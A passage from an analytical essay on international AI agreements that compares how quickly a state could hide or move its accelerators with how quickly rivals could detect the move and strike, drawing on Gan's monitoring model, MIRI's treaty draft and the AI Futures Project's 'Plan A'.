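A rival can protest quickly, but the violator can easily carry on. In the INF case, Russia answered about five years of American complaints with denials and counter-accusations while it finished testing the missile and began to deploy it. A protest is more useful when it includes a deadline and a demand for inspection, because it then also produces evidence.

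Sanctions work better against a long breakout than a short one. They could deprive a hidden project of new accelerators and spare parts, which matters because the hardware used in large training runs needs constant repairs. But they would do little in the first few months to a state that already owns its chips and has stocked up on parts. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced accelerators, so it has fewer new penalties to threaten. China could also retaliate by limiting exports of rare-earth metals.

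Cyber sabotage is fast once prepared, and a government can deny responsibility for it. But if a state moves its accelerators to a new building with a new network, a rival may lose whatever access it had at the old one. To use that access, the rival would have to act before the chips left the declared site, when it had weaker evidence of a violation. Sabotage can also do less lasting damage than it appears to. Stuxnet destroyed centrifuges at Natanz, but the plant went on enriching uranium.

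Missiles are the only response here that could quickly destroy a large number of accelerators, and replacing them could take a year or more. They are also the response a government will most want to postpone. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend escalating in steps, partly because the violator can see from each step how seriously its rivals take the matter. That is sensible but slow. If a government gives a protest two weeks to work, sanctions four and sabotage another two, any missile strike comes eight weeks later than it could have. Preparing each step during the previous one wouldn't remove the wait, because the steps are meant to give the violator time to back down.

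### Arnold's objection

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, doubts that rivals would know when to start this process. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that supporters of MAIM rely too much on observing compute, chips and data centres. The decisive progress might instead come from better algorithms, model designs or ways of learning from data. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations by releasing R1, a model that had cost much less than comparable American ones.

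Arnold adds that progress may come in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to follow, and from any of a dozen or more laboratories. Spying to monitor a rival also looks much like spying to steal its secrets, so better monitoring could increase tension. A government might therefore miss a breakthrough and lose everything, or mistake harmless activity for a threat and attack without cause. Each side knows the other faces these risks, which gives both a reason to strike first.

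Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM, which they think makes the race less volatile. In their account, states sabotage projects they perceive as imminent threats, which implies that a state may act on partial evidence rather than proof. They also think red lines can deter even if they are somewhat vague, as America's threats against major cyberattacks do.

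A government that acts on less evidence can act sooner and is less likely to miss a breakthrough, but it will also be wrong more often, which makes mistaken attacks more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja would reduce these errors through inspections and regular talks. Those measures would help, but they are the ones a state planning to break out would be most likely to obstruct.

An exposure agreement avoids much of Arnold's objection because rivals need to know only where the accelerators are and whether missiles can reach them, which is easier than judging how close a laboratory is to superintelligence. A convoy leaving a declared site, or the excavation of a hall for a gigawatt cluster, is about as visible as anything in arms control. In his own list, Arnold treats chips and data centres as the observable part of the problem.

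The objection is stronger when the chips are spread over dozens of small buildings, where power use and waste heat reveal little. It applies in full to copied weights and to algorithms, which determine how much the hidden chips can do. A rival might therefore know that 20,000 accelerators were missing but not whether to treat that as an accounting error or an emergency.

Seeing an object also doesn't reveal its purpose. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States notices China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is racing ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud-computing service. A ban on undeclared stockpiles could remove some of this ambiguity, because an undeclared stockpile would be a violation whatever its purpose, and China could avoid a violation by declaring it. Under the basic promise alone, which covers only major AI sites, American officials would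 still have to guess China's motives.

### Acting on a false alarm

Iraq is the most damaging example of governments acting on an unconfirmed violation. Saddam Hussein's government had run illegal weapons programmes and obstructed inspectors for years, so in 2003 many governments believed it still had chemical and biological weapons. The United States and Britain invaded and found no stockpiles. Koch and colleagues remark that the invasion settled whether Iraq was complying, but caused enormous losses. In a smaller example, American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan in 1998. Roberts notes that the Clinton administration apparently never persuaded its critics that the plant had been involved in weapons work.

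The Iraqi case suggests that past cheating makes a later false alarm more believable. If a party to an exposure agreement had stretched the rules for years, with spare halls and exempt military sites, others might not believe it even when its explanation was honest.

Apparent signs of a violation would often have innocent explanations. A data centre cools down when its operators shut it for repairs, and lorries take racks away whenever a company replaces old chips. Suppose two countries have 50 declared sites between them and analysts check each one every week, which makes 2,600 checks a year. If one check in a thousand wrongly suggests that the owner is removing its accelerators, there will be two or three false alarms a year.

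If the two signs had the same error rate and their errors were independent, waiting for both would cut false alarms to about one every 385 years. But a major refit can produce both signs at once, because it makes the site colder and fills the road with lorries. Waiting might also add a week or two to the total of only three to ten weeks that a prepared rival would otherwise need.

Ambiguity would do the most harm during a crisis over something else, such as Taiwan. A government that feared an attack might move its accelerators to protect them, much as the Emirates is now considering scattering and burying data centres. To its rival, the move would look the same as the start of a breakout.

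Thomas Schelling described a similar problem with nuclear missiles in *Arms and Influence* (1966; passage reproduced on the blog Isegoria). A force that can react within fifteen minutes may deter well, but its owner faces an awful choice whenever a warning is uncertain. Forces that can survive an attack depend less on warning, so their owner can wait. An exposure agreement deliberately leaves both sides' data centres vulnerable to attack. Each government would still have its nuclear arsenal, but if it suspected that the other was about to strike its compute, it would have a reason to strike first or to start moving its own chips. Moving them would look to its rival like another violation.

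## Comparing breakout times with response times

Whether a government can safely wait for better evidence depends on how soon the other side could put the accelerators or the weights out of reach. That time varies by route, from a day or two for copying weights to years for digging new halls. The table collects the earlier estimates for the reference cluster and, in the row on weights, for a finished model of two trillion parameters. The rival's delay runs from the first violation until a missile attack takes effect. The delays for new sites and underground halls assume that the agreement treats construction itself as a violation.

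| Route | Breakout time | What the state gains | Likely first sign | Prepared rival's delay | Confidence in breakout time / delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying weights | 1–2 days to copy; days to 3 months before agents are working | A model that survives a strike, with little capacity to improve it | Often none; perhaps an informer | No attack can recover the copy | High for copying, low for the rest / high |
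| Splitting training across existing sites | 1–4 months | Training that can survive the loss of some sites | Heavier traffic between sites; orders to their owners | 2–7 months | Low / low |
| Moving into ready space | 1–3 weeks to empty the old site; 1–3 months to full operation | The whole cluster, almost unchanged | Lorries; a colder roof at the old site | 3–10 weeks | Medium / low |
| Moving to a new site | 4–12 months in an industrial building; 13 months to 3½ years on empty land | The whole cluster, with room to grow | Cleared land, a substation, orders for chillers | 2–7 months | Medium / low |
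| Building underground | 6–18 months in an existing cavern; 18 months to 4 years in new halls | A cluster that may survive even if rivals know where it is | Rubble, a new power line, a water intake | 2–7 months | Low / low |

High confidence here means the figure follows from simple arithmetic, medium means several real projects support it, and low means it is mostly judgement. The delay of 2–7 months allows one or two months for a first sign to appear, one to three months to work out what it means, and one to six weeks to decide and attack. An unprepared rival would need 7 to 42 months even if it saw lorries leaving a declared site. It would probably take longer to respond to the less visible routes, and might never act.

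Baker and colleagues point out that data centres need many specialised parts besides AI chips, so a supplier's documents could reveal a hidden site before any chips arrive. Signs of digging are harder to interpret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that evidence of underground construction may not show whether the builders are making a data centre or something else. Spies and whistleblowers could help settle that question, and the same paper considers human sources highly feasible.

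A rival can't respond in time to stop a copied model file from being used, and the problem gets worse if the copied model can do AI research. Barnett and Scher warn that breakout times may then be very short even with limited compute. Countries might have to delete such systems and go back to weaker ones, but inspectors would find it hard to verify that they had. Splitting training across smaller sites raises a different problem. If those sites fall outside the agreement, a state may break no rule by using them together, and a rival that noticed would have no violation to accuse it of.

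### Two defections through the timing test

Suppose a state keeps the reference cluster of H100s at one declared site and decides to move it into a mountain. A prepared state already has a tunnel with power and cooling, which it has described as an emergency store. An unprepared state needs eight months to fit out a disused mine near a power station. Either way, lorries take 19 days to carry the racks, and the cluster is back at full operation seven weeks after the move begins.

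In this example, a prepared rival takes 21 days to confirm that accelerators are leaving a declared site, or 90 days to confirm that the work at the mine is for a data centre. It then needs another 21 days to decide and attack. These are illustrative values from the middle of the estimated ranges.

| Days from the first violation | Unprepared defector, if fitting out the mine is a violation | Either defector, if the violation starts with the first lorry |
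|---|---|---|
| Rival's attack | 111 | 42 |
| Last racks reach safety | 259 | 19 |
| Cluster at full operation | 289 | 49 |
| Result at the protection line | Rival is 148 days early | Rival is 23 days late |

The result depends mostly on whether the clock starts before the accelerators are moved. If fitting out the mine counts as a violation, the rival could take almost eight months to confirm it and still attack in time. If only moving accelerators counts, the unprepared defector can lawfully spend eight months fitting out the mine and then has the same advantage as the prepared one.

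Changing the rival's speed matters less. Even a prepared rival's quickest total response time, three weeks, is two days too slow to stop a 19-day move. With GB200 racks the move would take six days. A fast rival could still do some damage during the move, since an attack on day 10 would catch roughly half of the H100 racks at the old site. But it would have to confirm the violation, hold its political debate and launch the attack in less time than the Cuban missile crisis took.

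In the table, the attack on day 42 would come a week before the cluster reached full operation. By then it would have to hit the tunnel's power lines and cooling, and the accelerators would survive. That might be enough for a rival that only wanted to delay training, but one that wanted to be able to destroy the hardware would have lost that ability more than three weeks before the attack.

### Gan's model of a pause

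The timing test treats detection time as fixed, but in practice it depends partly on luck. A state might keep to an agreement because its rivals could catch it in time, even if they usually wouldn't. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how likely timely detection has to be for a state to comply. Gan's model describes a pause, in which two countries stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. Under an exposure agreement, which the model doesn't cover, both would keep making their AI more capable.

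One country leads and the other is six months behind. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because 81 per cent of its initial progress comes from absorbing the leader's methods, and it would have less and less left to absorb. The catch-up time shrinks during the pause because both countries' compute keeps doubling every six months.

Each government then faces four possible outcomes. Gan values survival at 1 and sole control of advanced AI at 4, and assumes that a contested race gives each country half of that control, worth 2. Gan puts the chance of avoiding catastrophe at 90 per cent if neither country advances, 80 per cent if one does and 60 per cent if both do. The model subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff for development and 0.2 for pausing.

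| Payoff | What happens | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, breakout | The country advances and its rival doesn't answer | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| C, cooperation | Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| R, contested race | Both advance | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| S, waiting | The country pauses while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both therefore advance and get 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

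Monitoring changes the calculation. The monitoring rate, m, is the average number of findings a month that it would produce about a secret programme. The response window, w, is the number of months in which a finding still comes early enough to act on. For a cheating follower, Gan sets w equal to the catch-up time minus any delay before the leader can restart, and the main example assumes no delay. Findings arrive at random, so the chance of getting none in w months is e^(−mw). The chance of at least one, and therefore of timely detection, is:

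detection probability = 1 − e^(−mw)

If the leader finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and the cheater gets only the contested race, R. Otherwise the cheater gets T. Cheating doesn't pay if the average of those two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is no better than cooperation:

e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R ≤ C

Rearranging this gives the least monitoring that will deter:

m ≥ ln[(T − R) ÷ (C − R)] ÷ w

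With Gan's payoffs the logarithm is ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), or 0.383. The countries therefore need 0.383 ÷ 12 = 0.0319 findings a month at the start of the pause, and more as the window shrinks.

Monitoring also has to be cheap enough for both countries to accept. Each pays 27 units of value for every unit of m, whether or not anyone cheats, and will sign only if cooperation minus that cost is at least as good as racing:

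C − 27m ≥ R, so m ≤ (C − R) ÷ 27 = 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.0556

Monitoring can satisfy both conditions only if 0.383 ÷ w is at most 0.0556, so w must be at least 6.89 months. Gan calls this the critical window.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Value of cooperating after paying for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
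| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the monitoring needed to deter breakout costs more than the countries gain by cooperating, so both would rather race, which has a payoff of 1.0. Inspectors could still do the monitoring at month 24, but neither government would pay for it.

Halving the price of monitoring lowers the critical window to 3.45 months and keeps cooperation possible until month 31.8. By then, only about four months of the planned three-year pause remain, so the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating follower could overtake it, and the model no longer applies. Doubling the price raises the critical window to 13.79 months, which is longer than the 12 months available at the start, so no agreement is possible.

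### Why a 32 per cent chance of detection can be enough

A country that cheats successfully in Gan's example gains 0.7, the difference between 3.2 and 2.5. If its rival catches it in time, it loses 1.5, because it gets 1.0 instead of 2.5. The loss is about twice the gain, so the chance of being caught doesn't need to be high. The two balance when:

detection probability = (T − C) ÷ (T − R) = 0.7 ÷ 2.2 = 32 per cent

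At the start of the pause, removing the incentive to cheat takes so little monitoring that a secret programme would run for an average of 31 months before anyone found it. The window is only 12 months, so monitoring this weak would fail the timing test in an average case.

But probable detection deters only a government that weighs the risks and benefits roughly as its rival expects. A country might cheat anyway because its leaders value control more than Gan assumes, or because they underestimate their rival's intelligence services. If it does cheat, it has a 68 per cent chance of succeeding.

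A more cautious government could ask for better odds. To keep the chance of a successful breakout below some level, the countries need:

m ≥ ln(1 ÷ tolerated chance) ÷ w

Limiting a breakout's chance of success to 10 per cent requires 0.192 findings a month at the start. At Gan's price that costs 5.2, more than three times the whole gain from cooperating. If the countries spent that entire gain on monitoring, a breakout would still succeed 51 per cent of the time. In this example, two governments can afford enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive but not enough to make it unlikely to work. A government that thinks losing the AI race would end its independence may find that risk hard to accept.

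### Carrying the logic over to exposed data centres

Parts of Gan's reasoning carry over to an exposure agreement, though Gan did not model one. Cooperation would mean that both countries leave their sites exposed, and breakout would mean that one protects its compute while the other's stays exposed. In the contested race, both would harden their sites. The window would be the time from the first violation until the compute is protected, minus the rival's response time.

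For the unprepared defector whose construction work counts as a violation, the window for detection is 259 − 21 = 238 days, or 7.8 months. If the rival takes an average of three months to confirm such work, m is one-third and the chance of timely detection is 93 per cent. The prepared defector's move takes 19 days, which is shorter than the rival's 21-day response, so no amount of monitoring deters it unless the rival can respond faster.

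If the rival cut its response time to a week, the fastest estimated earlier, it would have 12 days to confirm a violation by the prepared defector. If confirmation took 21 days on average, the rival would have a 44 per cent chance of acting before the last racks reached safety. The timing test still fails, because confirmation and response would take an average of 28 days and the defector needs only 19, but a 44 per cent risk might be enough to deter. It would be enough with Gan's payoffs, though nobody knows whether real governments would value the outcomes that way.

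The response in Gan's example doesn't apply well to an agreement to keep compute exposed. In a pause, the leader can answer cheating by restarting its own research, which in Gan's example it can do at once. An exposed country can't harden its own sites nearly as fast, so its quick response is to attack, which Gan's payoffs don't include. An attack would hurt the cheater more than a contested race. If it lowered the cheater's payoff from 1.0 to −2, for instance, a 13 per cent chance of timely detection would be enough to deter cheating. But the threat to restart in Gan's example is credible only because racing (1.0) is better for the leader than waiting (0.6). A government that expected nuclear retaliation might well prefer waiting to attacking, and a cheater that knew this would have little reason to fear an attack.

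Breakout time would also shrink for different reasons. An exposure agreement lets everyone keep developing AI, so growing compute doesn't help a cheater overtake a leader that has paused. Breakout time shrinks because newer racks take fewer lorries to move, states accumulate spare data halls that the agreement allows, and better algorithms reduce the amount of compute a cheater needs to hide. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, predicts that AI will at some point advance without big data centres. Leaving those data centres exposed would then deter very little, however quickly rivals could attack.

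### Testing the assumptions

Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the results are sensitive to them. If the leader expected 60 per cent of control in a contested race instead of 50, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the last date for cooperation would move earlier, from month 18.9 to month 2.9. The value of 27 for the burden of monitoring is also an assumption.

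The risks of catastrophe matter as much. Gan's wider simulation of the same scenario puts the risk at 80 per cent in a race and 2.3 per cent after a full pause, a much larger gap than the one reflected in the payoffs. With those figures, the leader would at first rather wait than respond to a breakout by racing, and the follower would know this. Safety research gradually makes a race less deadly, so the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. Cooperation is then possible only until month 10.4. A greater shared danger can therefore weaken an agreement, because the punishment becomes too dangerous to carry out.

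*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a different game, in which deterrence fails. It argues that in a nuclear standoff, a more destructive war makes each side more reluctant to strike first. In its AI race, a country can't reduce the chance of a global catastrophe by waiting, so it doesn't hold back even when the expected disaster is enormous. Gan's countries can cooperate largely because restraint does reduce the danger, and that reduction accounts for 0.9 of the 1.5 they gain. If the risk of catastrophe were 20 per cent regardless of how many countries advanced, the critical window in Gan's model would be 44 months, longer than the pause itself.

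The model also assumes that every finding is true and public, but real evidence is often neither. Epoch AI's estimate of the number of accelerators smuggled into China still spans more than a fivefold range, so a very large movement of chips can leave plenty of evidence that doesn't establish its size. If only half of the true findings persuaded the rival's government, the same spending would produce half as many useful findings. That would have the same effect as doubling the price of monitoring, which rules out an agreement from the start in Gan's example.

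If the leader restarted after every false finding, a rate of two or three a year, as in the earlier example of weekly checks on 50 sites, would probably end the pause within its first year. A government could wait for confirmation before restarting, but waiting makes the last date for cooperation earlier. A one-month delay between a finding and the restart moves that date from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it to month 10.9.

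Gan counts the resources spent on monitoring but not the secrets that inspectors might learn. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which sets out MIRI's proposed halt, accepts leaks of sensitive information as a drawback of the agreement. In Gan's example, the countries cooperate at the start only if monitoring costs less than 47. If losing secrets hurt each country about three-quarters as much as paying for inspection, neither would sign. Countries might lose fewer secrets under an exposure agreement, because its inspectors would need to see less.

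Another assumption is that the leader has lost once the follower overtakes it. Gan's own simulation gives some reason to doubt this. A follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but then it has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's pace. If the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months, it is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. If only that final milestone mattered, the follower's breakout would not be decisive.

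A temporary lead could still be enough if the follower used it quickly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that countries change their strategic weapons slowly. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, part of the next generation of the American nuclear deterrent, began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. If AI greatly accelerated research, a rival might find ways to defeat such weapons faster than their owner could modify them. A country that fears a sudden military breakthrough could therefore reasonably treat being overtaken as the point of no return, though this would be a poor choice for one that fears losing a longer race.

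It also stops making sense when the two countries are level, because a secret advance by either one puts it ahead immediately. Gan then considers different sizes for a decisive lead. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, no affordable amount of monitoring can support an agreement at the original price of monitoring. If it takes 12 months, cooperation is possible until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, and relies only on its own research, is nearly as hard to restrain. It would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If monitoring were half the price, an agreement with this follower could at least begin.

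## Agreement terms that lengthen breakout, and objections to them

In the earlier timing test, lorries took 19 days to empty a declared site of 100,000 H100s, and a prepared rival took 42 days to confirm the move, decide and attack. Negotiators could close that gap by slowing the defector or speeding up the rival, and they have six main kinds of terms to work with. None does much about model weights, which a state can copy in a day or two.

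| Term | Route it slows | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrating accelerators at declared sites | Splitting training across existing sites | A quick move out of a large site | Small owners give up their hardware; one disaster can destroy more |
| Chip inventory | Diverting and stockpiling chips | Chips that the first count missed | Exposes business secrets and gives rivals a target list |
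| Limits on spare powered space and excavation | Moving into ready space; building underground | Small buildings; exempt military sites | Less room for data centres to grow |
| Advance notice of moves | Relocation | Moves from undeclared sites | Delays routine replacement of chips |
| Standing inspections | Relocation and stockpiling | Undeclared sites | Intrusion, and possible leaks |
| Responses agreed beforehand | None directly; rivals act sooner on every route | Breaches that rivals confirm too late | Less time to catch a mistake |

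### Slowing the defector

MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, contains the most detailed rules on concentrating chips in monitored facilities. It would ban any group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside those facilities. Countries would have 120 days to find, list and gather their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, but a university with a few servers might have to send them to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

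Concentrating compute in a few places would close off one of the faster breakout routes, training across small sites that the agreement never listed. It should also slow a full evacuation. The 1.1 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 in June 2026 would fill about 600 lorries if they were all in GB200 racks, and clearing them at ten loads a day would take two months. But a state that needed only one reference cluster could still get it out in six days. Governments that fear attack by a third country will also be reluctant to concentrate their compute. After Iran's drones hit data centres in the Gulf, the Emirates decided to disperse theirs.

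An inventory works better against slow diversion than against a sudden move. MIRI's draft requires an updated register every 90 days, but a state could remove the reference cluster in 19 days, so inspectors need a way to check between updates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes two methods. Physical inspections could begin immediately but need access to the site, while mechanisms built into the chips could report their location remotely. MIRI's team thinks on-chip mechanisms secure enough for this need another two to five years of development. MIRI's draft also counts broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction, so a state couldn't explain missing chips by saying it had scrapped them.

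Limits on spare powered space would probably lengthen breakout the most. A move takes one to three months if a hall is ready, at least four months if not, and more than a year on empty land. The limits also make the preparations a violation. In the earlier example of the disused mine, this meant the rival was 148 days early instead of 23 days late.

Such a rule might cap unused power and cooling at 10 megawatts per building outside declared sites, since satellites can usually recognise buildings with more. Underground, inspectors could check a cap on electricity more easily than a cap on digging, because countries also dig mines and metro lines. Honest developers could comply by declaring a hall when they start building it. Military bases are the weak point, since both governments would want exemptions for command bunkers, and an exempt bunker with 150 megawatts would give a defector what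 it needs. The limit also wouldn't stop a state from hiding racks in ordinary warehouses, although it would keep them idle for longer.

### Speeding up the rival

MIRI's draft also requires 14 days' notice and approval from the treaty's technical staff before any transfer of AI chips. A rival who sees an unannounced lorry full of racks would then know at once that it is a violation. Inspectors who live near the site could report it the same day.

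*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) warns that governments may see on-site inspections as intrusive and a threat to privacy and sovereignty. An exposure agreement could reduce these concerns by keeping most inspectors at the gate, where they would count racks going in and out without seeing what the machines compute. Inspectors would still need to enter the halls occasionally to check that the remaining racks contained accelerators.

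The table below shows the timing test for the reference cluster, rerun with two guesses: that notice and standing inspectors cut the time to confirm a breach from 21 days to 3, and that agreeing on a response beforehand cuts the time to decide and attack from 21 days to 7.

| Terms in force | Rival's attack | H100 racks, safe on day 19 | GB200 racks, safe on day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 42 | 23 days late | 36 days late |
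| Notice and standing inspectors | Day 24 | 5 days late | 18 days late |
| Notice, inspectors and an agreed response | Day 10 | 9 days early | 4 days late |

Even the fastest rival in the table would respond too late to stop a move of GB200 racks. A quicker response would have to work without missiles. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, accelerators stop working unless they keep receiving encrypted "continue" messages from the rival country. Withholding the messages could stop the chips almost immediately without damaging them, so a government could reverse the decision if it had made a mistake. However, the mechanism would also let each country shut down much of the other's economy, and Davidson warns that a defector might secretly disable it first.

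A short breakout time also gives both sides a reason to act first. A rival with six days' warning has good reason to attack on the first suspicious report, and an owner who expects that has good reason to start moving its compute. Lengthening breakout eases the pressure on both. Speeding up the rival's response helps only the rival, and it leaves less time to discover that a convoy was carrying routine replacements, so lengthening breakout is safer where negotiators can choose between the two.

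### Mutually assured compute destruction

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which it presents as a recommendation, not a prediction, would put new accelerators where their owner can't protect them. Under its Plan A, the United States would build its post-deal compute in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada. The United States couldn't defend a site in Mongolia against China, so if Chinese forces came to seize it, the Americans would destroy the accelerators as they left. The Chinese would do the same in Canada. *AI 2040* calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

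One argument for putting the sites so close to the rival is that if they were further away, the two countries might fight over them, or one might seize and hold them. Both might also decide that destroying them was too expensive. When a site is next door to a rival, its owner knows it will lose the site anyway, so it has a strong reason to destroy the machines itself, which makes a missile strike unnecessary.

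The two countries would also keep agreed reserves of compute in "cold storage", to fall back on if the deal collapsed. The reserves would be much smaller than the working compute, and their proportions would reflect the balance of power before the deal. According to Forethought, the United States would hold 80 per cent of the world's reserve compute and China 8 per cent. By 2040 the United States would have 35 per cent of working compute and China 20 per cent.

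This arrangement blocks relocation mainly through geography. Mongolia borders only Russia and China, so American racks would have to leave by air or cross one of those countries overland. A large cargo aircraft carries about 100 tonnes, so moving one reference cluster of GB200s would take ten flights, which might work once. Moving ten million H100-equivalents would take 1,000 flights, and China could close the air routes long before the last one. Burying the accelerators inside a mountain in Mongolia wouldn't help much either, because soldiers could still walk in through the entrance even if missiles couldn't penetrate the rock.

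Under the plan, a state could still copy its weights home and run them on its reserve or on hidden chips. Each side would also openly keep its reserve out of the other's reach, so the agreement would limit how much compute a state can protect but wouldn't reduce it to zero.

The authors aren't confident that the deal would last. One estimates a 50 per cent chance, roughly, that an international slowdown would break down or seriously degrade within ten years. Another estimates a risk of around 20 per cent that a covert project would overtake the deal, or come close enough to force a reaction. These are rough judgements about an agreement that also slows AI development, so they don't apply directly to one that only keeps compute exposed. Past agreements offer some support for the first estimate. *Introducing Plan A* notes that the START nuclear treaties lasted for decades before Russia's war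 in Ukraine helped to end them, while the 2015 deal with Iran began to fail within a few years.

### MIRI's halt on development

Plan A allows and even encourages both countries to keep building compute. MIRI's agreement restricts what they may do with that compute. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and restricts research into better algorithms. People could keep using existing models.

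The limit on training wouldn't by itself give rivals much warning. At the speed quoted earlier for H100s, the reference cluster would pass 10²⁴ operations in under eight hours. The extra time comes from the gap between the models the treaty allows and the ones it is meant to prevent. Training a model the size of Grok 4, which still isn't superintelligence, would take the same cluster about five months. Rivals who missed the protection deadline would therefore have months left before the defector caught up with the models of 2025. Under an exposure agreement, the defector may already have a frontier model on the day it moves its chips, so this extra time could be very short.

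MIRI's team accepts that breakout stays short if the chips aren't dismantled. If countries dismantled both the chips and the factories that make them, the team thinks a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. It decided against this to preserve the benefits of current AI, and relies on verification and the will to enforce the rules. Even without dismantling, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists as large drawbacks the loss of AI capabilities, the end of America's technological lead, losses for industry and investors, and some new openings for authoritarian abuse. It also says that the political will doesn't yet exist. An exposure agreement requires much less of a government, which can sign it without intending to slow down.

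### Host countries and hostage data centres

Dave Friedman objects that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than sovereign countries. He expects host governments to bargain over security guarantees, access to technology and a share of the profits. They would have a lot to bargain over, because the plan depends on Chinese forces being able to enter Mongolia quickly and American forces being able to do the same in Canada, which neither host is likely to welcome.

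One critic quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres, especially if the reason is that Canada makes a soft target. Mowshowitz replies that this isn't an especially hard part of the problem if the economics work, and that peace treaties often contain concessions that looked impossible until they were signed. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't address the risk that a host later withdraws its consent. If a new Canadian government closed the sites, it would remove one country's exposed compute and leave the other's in place. The agreement would need to provide for that before construction began.

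Friedman also objects that vulnerability doesn't necessarily produce stability. Unlike nuclear forces that can survive a first strike, exposed data centres could tempt a government to seize or sabotage them, or to destroy them during a false alarm.

The scorched-earth rule, if it works, answers the objection about seizure, because an invader would capture only wreckage. A first strike also gains less than the nuclear comparison suggests. If China destroyed the American accelerators in Mongolia, the United States could still destroy the Chinese ones in Canada with ordinary forces, which don't need the lost compute. The objection about false alarms is harder to answer, because a government that mistook a power failure for a defection could set off the loss of both countries' data centres within hours.

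It could also do so deliberately. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* describes a scenario in which China depends less on AI compute than the United States does, and triggers the destruction because it would lose less. The essay also objects that Plan A's only way to settle disputes short of destruction is for two presidents to threaten each other. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better design, and thinks even the loose version is better than no deal. The objection seems right for an exposure agreement too. The parties will disagree about empty halls and missing racks many times before anybody defects, and a panel that had to rule within days would be a small burden compared with the alternatives.

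Friedman would start with narrow duties and limited inspections, and let either side withdraw after a fixed notice period. Such an agreement would be easier to sign. But in an exposure agreement, a withdrawal clause lets either side break out lawfully, so the notice period would have to be longer than the 18 months to four years that a rival might need to bury its own compute.

### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

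Wildeford and Delaney doubt that threats of sabotage would deter a rival. They compare AI with nuclear weapons, where everyone can see an attack coming, knows who launched it and expects the reply to succeed. AI development has no equally clear moment at which to respond. Governments currently regard training a model as normal business, but would regard a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage. The attack might also fail, and its target could threaten retaliation. They note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation.

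The reply under their article defends MAIM but agrees that poor visibility and doubts about whether an attack would work make the standoff less stable than the nuclear one. It suggests that states could agree to centralise compute, report where it is and leave it unhardened. Some limits wouldn't need an agreement, since a state could threaten to sabotage any large underground data centre while its rival was building it.

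Clear terms help with the first of these problems. "No accelerators leave this site without notice" is a far better red line than "no superintelligence". Clear terms do much less to reduce the fear of retaliation, because a missile strike on Ohio would still be an attack on the United States even if the treaty permitted it. Plan A's odd geography helps here. Chinese troops entering Mongolia would be a serious act, but less dangerous than a strike on American soil, and it would leave the Americans to destroy their own machines.

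Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, is most worried about whether a government would choose to carry out the threat. If the United States defects, China can carry out the threat, and both countries lose their data centres, or it can race, and both keep them. Destroying the data centres would bring a certain and immediate economic loss. It would also worsen China's position, leaving it with a tenth as much compute as the United States instead of about half as much. Reluctance to trigger mutual destruction makes nuclear deterrence work, but it makes this plan fail. The plan holds only while both governments firmly believe that a rapid race would be worse for them than losing the data centres, and a change of government could end that belief.

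Davidson suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without a human decision. This would make the threat credible. But an automatic system would need far better evidence than the weekly checks on 50 sites in the earlier example, which produced two or three false alarms a year. Cutting off the "continue" messages seems a better first step, since a frightened government would more readily take a step it could undo.

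### Compute that states could redirect

Davidson objects more broadly that Plan A would accumulate "dry tinder", because compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040 while the deal held back the software. The project itself estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times faster. The explosion would therefore run 25 times faster (5 × 5) if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it collapsed in 2040, when a process that would have taken a year might take less than a day.

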